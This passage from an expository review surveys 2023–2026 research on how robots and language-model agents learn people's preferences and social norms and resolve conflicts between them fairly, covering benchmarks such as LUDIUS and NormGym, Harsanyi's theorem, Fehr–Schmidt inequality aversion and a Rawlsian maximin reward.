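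If individual ratings typically differ from a scene's true average by about 1.2 points, the average of three ratings will be off by about 0.7 by chance. Much of the 0.78 error in Karpinski and colleagues' result may therefore come from who happened to rate each picture. Neither study tested fairness between people.

### From a request to a route

People can also tell a robot what they want. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, describe a robot that turns spoken-style requests into changes in how it moves:

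1. A vision-language model examines the camera image and lists the type of room, the lighting, nearby objects and whether people are present.
2. A language model turns the person's request into a written rule, such as keeping well away from people in the kitchen, and stores it with the conditions under which it applies. It can change or delete older rules, but must not add any that conflict with reaching the destination or avoiding collisions.
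3. Another language model selects the rules that fit the current scene and converts them into four weights between 0 and 1, for taking an efficient route, keeping away from objects, keeping away from people, and speed.
4. A navigation policy uses the weights to choose its movements. It has already practised with many combinations of weights, so it needs no retraining.

As in MORAL, the reward is a weighted sum, but here the weights can change when the robot enters another room or someone walks in.

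In a user study, 24 people looked at pictures of rooms and described how they would like a robot to move there. They then rated the rules that two language models had written from their requests. The better model's rules scored 6.35 out of 7 for being easy to interpret, and its explanations of them scored 5.88. Participants never saw a robot follow their rules, so these ratings don't measure whether they would have liked how it moved.

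The researchers tested a real robot separately, with five runs for each instruction. The table shows the averages for an office and a home.

| Place | Instruction | Distance from people | Speed | Length of route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | none | 1.01 m | 0.23 m/s | 2.82 m |
| Office | keep away from people | 1.25 m | 0.17 m/s | 2.66 m |
| Office | slow down near people | 1.07 m | 0.09 m/s | 2.83 m |
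| Home | none | 1.42 m | 0.24 m/s | 3.26 m |
| Home | keep away from people | 2.01 m | 0.09 m/s | 3.88 m |
| Home | take the shortest route | 1.94 m | 0.09 m/s | 2.96 m |

The robot followed each instruction, but other parts of its behaviour changed too. When told to take the shortest route at home, it shortened its route by 30 centimetres but slowed down so much that, by these averages, the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14. That might not suit someone who wanted the robot out of her way quickly.

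The robot also reacts slowly to a change of scene. Reading the image takes about 10 seconds, and calculating new weights takes another 3. In that time, the robot covers about 3 metres at its normal office speed, more than the length of the test route. The policy can still avoid collisions during this delay, but a person who steps into the room may be gone before the robot starts giving her more space. Here too, the tests covered comfort and efficiency, not fairness.

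### What different people would have a robot do

Vision-language and language models increasingly make such choices themselves, so it matters whether their choices vary as people's do. For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 descriptions of situations at home and gave each of 100 people 40 of them. For each situation, participants marked the robot behaviours they considered appropriate or inappropriate and picked the one they would put first. This combines a simple rating with a choice among about ten options. The study covered companionship and everyday help, not fairness.

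Participants often accepted behaviour they would not have chosen. In one situation, the robot's battery is low and it has a task in about 25 minutes. Of the 16 people who gave a valid first choice, 11 wanted it to recharge and one wanted it to keep someone company quietly. Yet 12 of the 17 respondents considered quiet company appropriate.

The researchers gave seven language models the same situations, each with 16 personality descriptions. When the number of answers was equal, people gave an average of 4.68 different behaviours per situation, while the models gave between 2.06 and 3.46. The models' choices were still reasonable as a single recommendation for everyone. The answer that GPT-5.6 Sol gave most often across its personalities matched 41% of participants' first choices, and participants explicitly rejected it only 12% of the time. The most popular human answer in each situation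 matched 49%, so no system that gives everybody the same answer could do much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the variation in participants' choices may come from individuals being inconsistent. Each participant saw one situation twice, and only 43 of 99 made the same first choice both times. On average, about half of the participants in a situation chose the most popular behaviour, so two different people would agree between a quarter and half of the time. The repeats therefore do not show that people agreed with themselves more often than with one another. With only one repeated situation per person, Xu and colleagues could not tell whether participants had stopped paying attention or had no firm preference.

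### Following the rule or the custom

Even if a model's choices are less varied than people's, its user can still tell it what she wants. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested whether this works, using 8,707 computer-generated household scenes in which values conflict. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching and crying, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her first. By default, the ten vision-language models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to put a different value first, they chose the wrong action about 80% of the time. Language models wrote the reactions of imaginary residents and used these to decide which value each action served, so the test measures whether models follow a stated priority, not whether real residents would consider their choices fair.

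Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, got much better results with written household rules. Their benchmark has 750 scored episodes in simulated homes, where a model controls a robot that can talk, move, carry objects and operate devices. The simulator checks where things end up, and an AI judge assesses what the robot said. One set of 100 episodes follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, with rules about things like who gets served first.

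A model might pass these episodes because it already knows Korean customs. To test this, the researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes. For example, the robot had to serve children before elders, or hand an object to an elder with one hand instead of two. Seven models had passed 57 of the 77 original combinations of model and episode, and they passed 56 of those 57 with the rules reversed. In the only failure, Gemini 4 Argon used up its allowed steps by repeatedly searching its memory. The models were evidently following the rules they had been given, even when those rules contradicted Korean custom.

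The contrast with *RobotValues* is partly due to how the tests work. The reversal test counts only cases in which the model had already succeeded, so it cannot measure how often models follow rules overall. A household rule also specifies the action, whereas a model told to put privacy first must work out which action protects privacy. Han and colleagues found that this step caused some of the failures.

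Models did have trouble when someone lifted a rule. In another Seollal episode, Emma wants something filling before an exam. A household rule forbids seaweed soup before exams. The family has also set aside rice cakes for a ceremony, but Grandma has said that everyone may now eat them. Kimi K3 correctly avoided the soup but still withheld the rice cakes despite Grandma's permission.

Serving order is closer to fairness than most of the behaviour in these studies because it determines who goes first. The reversal test shows that the models can follow a family's rule, and that they favour children as readily as elders. It does not show whether they would recognise a rule that treated somebody unfairly. The test also covers only one imaginary family, and as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, changing that family's rules does not show how models would perform in other cultures.

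### Two people in one room

A robot that knows what each person wants must still work out what to do when their wishes conflict. In one example from *LUDIUS*, a resident who feels hot asks for the living-room air conditioning, but another resident with a cold is sitting there and has asked to keep it off. The robot should explain the conflict and offer to cool the first resident's bedroom instead. In another example, Margaret wants an open notebook left where it is, and then Arthur asks the robot to bring it to him. The robot should leave the notebook in place and suggest that Arthur read it there.

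Negotiation of this kind was among the three weakest of the 15 skills tested, with models passing 63% to 68% of episodes for each. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, passed 84% of all episodes but 77% of those designed around several people. Each episode had one correct outcome, so the benchmark's designers had already decided whose wish should prevail. In both examples, the later request gives way. That seems sensible in these cases, but as a general rule it would favour whoever speaks first.

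Sethuraman and colleagues' navigation system, by contrast, stores a rule with its room, lighting and objects but not with the person who asked for it, and a new request replaces any rule it contradicts. If one resident wants the robot to keep its distance in the kitchen and another wants it to take the shortest route, the robot follows whoever spoke last. The researchers list conflicting preferences as a weakness and suggest that the robot ask before changing a rule.

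With StARS, a robot could predict both people's ratings, but it would still need a way to combine them. Suppose Ana would rate an offer of drinks 5 and Ben would rate it 2, while both would rate waiting 3. Offering drinks has the higher average, but waiting is better for the less satisfied person. If Ben just uses the scale a point lower than Ana does, adding a point to his ratings makes the lowest rating 3 for both options. But his low ratings might instead mean that the robot bothers him more, and it is impossible to tell which is true from the ratings alone.

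Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose weighing the reasons for each person's wish. They observe that most earlier work on personal robots assumes a single user. Their example is a robot that mediates between a caregiver and the person receiving care during a test of frailty. Each wish and each reason starts with a score τ between 0 and 1. The robot adds up the strengths of the reasons for a wish and subtracts those against it to get E. The final strength of the wish is:

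$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0 \\[2ex] \tau - \tau\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose one parent wants the robot to vacuum now because guests are coming, and the other wants it to wait because the baby is asleep. Both wishes start at 0.5. If the guests count for 0.8 and the baby for 0.6, vacuuming ends at 0.52 and waiting at 0.48. If the robot then sees that the baby's door is open and raises the baby's score to 0.9, waiting ends at 0.505 and vacuuming at 0.495. The parents can see which reason changed the decision, which a pooled reward model would not show them. But whoever sets the scores can decide the dispute.

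A reasonable decision can become unfair when it is repeated. If the robot offers drinks every evening because the average rating is higher, Ben loses every time. To take turns, the robot would need a record of whose wishes it had already followed, like the doughnut counts in Alamdari and colleagues' simulated shop, but neither StARS nor the navigation system keeps one.

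## Learning norms from rules, reactions and roles instead of comparisons

Ana's and Ben's ratings of an offer of drinks show what each likes, but not whether a household robot ought to let them take turns. Some researchers conclude that a machine should learn the standards for its job and use people's preferences only as evidence about those standards. Others have built systems that infer norms from what a group does or punishes, or that start from a philosopher's principle of justice.

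### Why preferences may be the wrong target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the idea that a machine should satisfy its user's preferences, or the combined preferences of everyone it affects. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, and that preferences can adapt to bad conditions. A worker who has always received three dollars out of ten may stop wanting more, and a machine that gave her what she prefers would keep her at three dollars. To decide whether her present preference should count, the machine needs a further standard, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it should be aligned with that standard.

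They illustrate the difference with a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy these stories, most may say yes. That is good evidence about enjoyment, but whether the chatbot should produce the stories also depends on the authors' rights. One remedy would be to give copyright holders a veto, however many users disagree.

On this view, the right standard depends on the machine's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should help its user without harming others, and should leave hard choices to the user. The people with a stake in each kind of system should negotiate its standards.

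The usual technical argument for combining preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that numbers called utilities can represent everyone's preferences and the machine's, including preferences between risky options. Suppose also that the machine prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. If people share the same beliefs about what will happen, the machine's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

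$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem does not supply the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, but this assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that such comparisons need a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide. They also doubt that utilities can represent everyone's preferences, since a person may think neither of two options is better without thinking they are equal.

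### Someone still has to apply the rule

Suppose the residents of a care home agree that a robot must serve snacks fairly. Their rule does not cover the case where one resident has waited longest and another missed lunch. Someone has to judge which way of serving applies the rule better, and a pairwise comparison can record that judgement. A rater watches two recordings and picks the one in which the robot follows the rule more closely. The same Bradley–Terry formula applies, although the rater answers a different question.

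Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this. They point out that people who rate language models' replies already judge them by standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and do not simply report what they would want as users. Their dispute with preference learning is therefore mainly about what these judgements are evidence of.

This affects how developers should treat disagreement. A majority has some claim to prevail if answers express people's wishes, but if answers are evidence about a standard, the majority may be wrong, for example because most raters overlook insults aimed at a group they don't belong to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing the raters most directly affected by the harm, who may also understand it best. When people disagree strongly, developers might even give all the weight to the person who objects most.

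Comparisons cannot replace an agreement between people. A resident can pick one rule over another without hearing her neighbours' reasons or promising to keep the rule she picks. But comparisons are still useful, because people may agree on the words "fair shares" and not discover that they mean different things until they compare actual divisions.

If people cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a machine follow the norm they *would* agree to, or that each party run its own system where this hardly affects others. Neither suggestion helps much with the village harvest, because the villagers may disagree about what they would agree to, and they have to share a single crop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous in such cases, but they expect people to agree on principles more easily than on a ranking of every outcome. That expectation is most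 plausible for minimum requirements, such as that nobody should go without food.

### Preferences made from memory, identity and context

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) try to explain how people choose without assuming that they have fixed preferences. They compare the mind to a language model that continues a text. Someone facing a choice in effect answers three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

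In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she likes apples, she will probably eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. Her preference depends on her memories, her identity and the context.

Leibo and colleagues also cite a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza, one of the peoples who played the ultimatum game. The bow makers made effective bows without understanding some of the design trade-offs. They often justified their choices by saying this was the Hadza way, which fits the theory better than the idea that they had calculated the best design.

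Preference learning can accommodate much of this. A Bradley–Terry model only needs inputs that predict people's answers, even if people have no scores in their heads, and those inputs can include the situation and the person's role. But if the theory is right, the rater's own situation matters too. Someone paid to judge clips may answer differently than they would as a resident waiting for a snack. Describing the role in the question may help, since Krupka and colleagues found that the same students could report the norms of two countries.

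The theory's definition of a norm resembles a comparison. Choosing A over B is normative in a given context if strangers conventionally reward choosing A or punish choosing B. These rewards and punishments, called *sanctions*, include smiles, gossip and fines, and they also inform bystanders. For example, when someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers, even if the prime minister never hears the remark. An ordinary comparison, however, records what a rater chooses, which may differ from what her community would approve of.

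The theory even gives a reason to use comparisons alongside negotiated rules. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, such as laws, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People generally agree about examples of an implicit norm but cannot state the rule behind it, so a committee could not write it down. Raters could still tell which of two robots stood too close.

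Norms can also change quickly. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority passed about 25% of the group. A reward model trained before such a change would be out of date.

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than utility-based theories because it explains all the same behaviour with one mechanism. However, that mechanism is a network trained on a vast amount of human culture, and such a network could probably account for almost any behaviour after the fact. Explaining known behaviour is therefore weak support for the theory. A stronger test would be whether it predicts something new, such as how newcomers pick up a community's norms.

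### Inferring a group's principle from play

*Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model could work out a group's principle by watching its members play the ultimatum game. The players were copies of GPT-4 instructed to be selfish, fair or altruistic. An assistant, also GPT-4, started with a random policy. After each round of games, a separate copy of GPT-4 read what had happened and rewrote the assistant's policy in words to match the group's. The copies that played for the assistant saw only this policy. The researchers ran each experiment 20 times, with five rounds of learning.

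When everyone in the group followed the same principle, the assistant's offers closely matched the group's after a single revision. Selfish players offered nothing and altruistic ones offered everything, so their offers were much clearer evidence than real players' offers would be.

In a group that was 80% selfish and 20% altruistic, the assistant became selfish in about 80% of runs and altruistic in about 20%. It learned only one principle in each run, so a community that used such an assistant would get either the majority's norm or the minority's, more or less by chance.

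The assistant also failed to apply the learned principle to a new good. When an assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars had to divide grams of medicine, its offers mostly followed its initial policy, which the researchers had set to altruistic. The assistant learned more slowly when the players' manners contradicted their offers, as when altruistic players were rude, and after five rounds its offers still did not fully match theirs.

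The researchers treat the medicine result as a lack of robustness, but a group that is selfish with money might well share medicine, and we cannot learn from games about dollars whether it would. A rater could compare two ways of dividing medicine directly. Observed play does have advantages, since it shows what players do when their own money is at stake, and the assistant's written policy is easier to inspect than a reward model's scores. But like other records of behaviour, observed play reveals only a descriptive norm.

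### Learning to refuse an unfair advantage

People can also learn a principle from someone else's reactions. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024) studied ultimatum game offers that favour the responder. People commonly refuse 10 cents out of a dollar, but they are much less willing to refuse 90 cents just because the proposer would get only 10.

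In the first experiment, 200 participants first responded to offers for themselves. They then made decisions on behalf of another responder, the "Teacher", and learned after each one whether the Teacher would have accepted or refused. The researchers had set the Teacher's answers in advance. For half of the participants, the Teacher usually refused any unequal offer, while for the others the Teacher refused only offers that gave the responder the smaller share. Finally, participants responded for themselves again.

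Participants whose Teacher disliked all inequality refused offers of 70 cents and 90 cents more often than at the start, by about 9 and 12 percentage points respectively. The other group showed no significant change on these offers. Neither group refused equal splits significantly more often, so participants had not just become more willing to refuse every offer.

Participants might have memorised an answer for each offer or inferred an underlying attitude. Zhang and colleagues compared these explanations using a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. In its simplest form, the value of an offer to a responder who would get x while the proposer kept y is:

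$$U = x - \alpha\max(y-x,\,0) - \beta\max(x-y,\,0)$$

The number α measures "envy", or dislike of getting less than the other player, and β measures "guilt", or dislike of getting more. Accepting 70 cents is worth 70 − 40β, accepting 90 cents is worth 90 − 80β, and refusing is worth 0. Refusing is therefore better than accepting 70 cents if β is above 1.75, and better than accepting 90 cents if β is above 1.125. Anyone whose guilt is strong enough to make her refuse 70 cents should also refuse 90 cents, even if nobody has shown her how to respond to that offer.

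In the model that best fitted participants' choices, they gradually inferred the Teacher's envy and guilt. This model fitted better than several reinforcement learning models that learned the value of accepting and refusing from feedback. A version with fixed envy and guilt also fitted better than those models, so part of the advantage came from the envy and guilt formula and not from learning.

In a second experiment, participants got no feedback on offers of 10 or 90 cents. Those whose Teacher refused 70 cents still became more likely to refuse 90 cents on the Teacher's behalf, as the formula predicts. They also rated the 90-cent offer as less fair when they played for themselves again. But their own refusals of it rose by only about 6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.060). The experiment is good evidence that people extended the Teacher's principle to new offers,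 and weaker evidence that they would pay to follow it themselves. It does not show how long the change lasts, or whether participants were partly doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

Unlike comparisons between divisions, the Teacher's refusals show where approval turns into disapproval. But a refusal is also a kind of comparison, between the offer and nobody getting anything, so designers could include that outcome among the options that raters compare.

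The results also suggest that raters may adopt an official standard if researchers correct their answers until they match it. The raters' later agreement would then be weak evidence of the norms they held before training.

### Discovering a rule that nobody explains

A newcomer to a community has no teacher to answer every question and must learn from what happens to everyone. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation in simple simulated places such as a café or a library. A language model controls the newcomer, which has its own task, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Five to nine other simulated people go about their business under a hidden norm. Anyone can break the norm, but a red cross then marks the offender for one step.

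The benchmark has 50 arbitrary norms, so that models cannot rely on customs they already know. The norms concern where people may go, how or when they may move, what shape a queue must take, and who may use seats, doors or other shared resources. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn a norm and keeps a written belief about it. The researchers then freeze this belief and test the newcomer with new starting positions and goals. The newcomer passes if it finishes its task without ever violating the norm. The table shows the pass rates for tests in a familiar layout.

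| Newcomer | All norms | Norms for sharing resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 84.8% |
| Best person on each norm | 88% | 67% |

The models struggled mainly to discover the norm, since GPT-5.6 Sol followed it far more reliably when told what it was. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals if violations are ignored, and still passed 51.3% of tests in unfamiliar layouts. The human figures cover 25 of the norms and show the best result Li and colleagues observed on each, so an average person would probably score lower. The resource-sharing figures come from only 33 tests per model, and the study did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

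The models' beliefs improved mostly in the first 50 steps. The models learned most from their own violations, less from other people's, and hardly anything from seeing people act without punishment. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that people must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this belief while others made 173 such moves without a penalty, and revised it only after receiving a penalty for a move of its own. Human participants, by contrast, reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on others' experience and their own.

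The experiment's design may explain part of this difference. The models had a permanent record of violations but could see only the last ten steps of everything else, so they lost most of the evidence from permitted behaviour. This does not fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's mistake, because with roughly three such moves per step, even the last ten steps would usually have contained many that contradicted its belief.

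Training a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other people's actions broke a norm helped a little. Its pass rate on new norms rose from 0% to 13.7%, compared with 2.0% when it learned only to choose actions. It still made almost no use of other people's behaviour. Leibo and colleagues' theory predicts that newcomers modelled on language models will adopt existing norms by observing sanctions. NormGym's newcomers often failed to do so, though real communities offer many more clues than a red cross.

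Sanctions can reveal a norm that no researcher thought to ask about, but only if somebody breaks the norm and somebody else reacts. NormGym guarantees both. The Tsimane, however, refused none of the 70 offers in their ultimatum games, so a newcomer who watched only for refusals would have found no sign of a norm about sharing. Raters could still have compared a generous offer with a stingy one.

A sanction also doesn't show that a norm is fair. One norm in NormGym requires people in orange, green and blue shirts to use different doors, and a newcomer succeeds by obeying it. A rater comparing two ways of assigning doors could object to sorting people by shirt colour at all.

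### Building in concern for the worst-off

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, worry that machines will learn unfair norms from unfair societies. They argue that preferences and existing behaviour describe how things are rather than how they ought to be, which is the concern of ethics. Their simulated agents, called RAWL·E, therefore start from *maximin*, the principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, of making the worst-off person's situation as good as possible.

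Each agent learns by reinforcement learning and adds an extra reward or penalty, F, to what it gets from its surroundings. In the general method, F depends on the lowest well-being in the group before and after the agent acts:

$$F = \begin{cases} +\xi & \text{if the lowest well-being rises} \\ 0 & \text{if it stays the same} \\ -\xi & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

In the experiments, ξ was 0.4, and an agent also received the penalty if it could have helped the worst-off agent but did not. Four agents gathered berries, which they could eat or throw to one another. In one scenario, each agent could harvest only its own plot, and some plots produced more than others. The table compares RAWL·E with agents that had no such principle, across 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps.

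| Average result | Without maximin | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

RAWL·E agents more often threw berries to neighbours who were doing badly, and total well-being rose. But well-being combines an agent's health with the berries it is carrying, and the extra reward encourages agents to raise its lowest value. The difference in the fewest berries eaten was not statistically significant.

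Maximin may not fully explain the results either. To avoid giving RAWL·E agents more reward overall, the researchers lowered their reward for eating a berry from 1 to 0.8 but kept the reward for throwing one to another agent at 0.5. This made giving food away relatively more rewarding for them even before maximin was applied. Testing the new rewards without maximin would show how much this mattered.

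A built-in principle can protect people whom raters would neglect. In the earlier example of eight comfortable households and two hungry ones, most households preferred equal shares, but maximin favours the need-based division because it raises the lowest value from 1 point to 2. Yet the choice of maximin also reflects the designers' view of what ought to be. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about ethics and that a principle can lead to results that seem wrong.

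Comparisons can help find those results. Suppose the only alternative to equal shares were a division worth 1.1 points to every household. It would be the better choice under maximin, although the eight comfortable households would lose 1.9 points each and the two hungry ones would gain only 0.1 each. By varying these numbers, researchers could find out how large a loss raters would accept to help the worst-off. The designers would then have to decide whether raters who reject maximin have found a fault in it or are only defending their own share.
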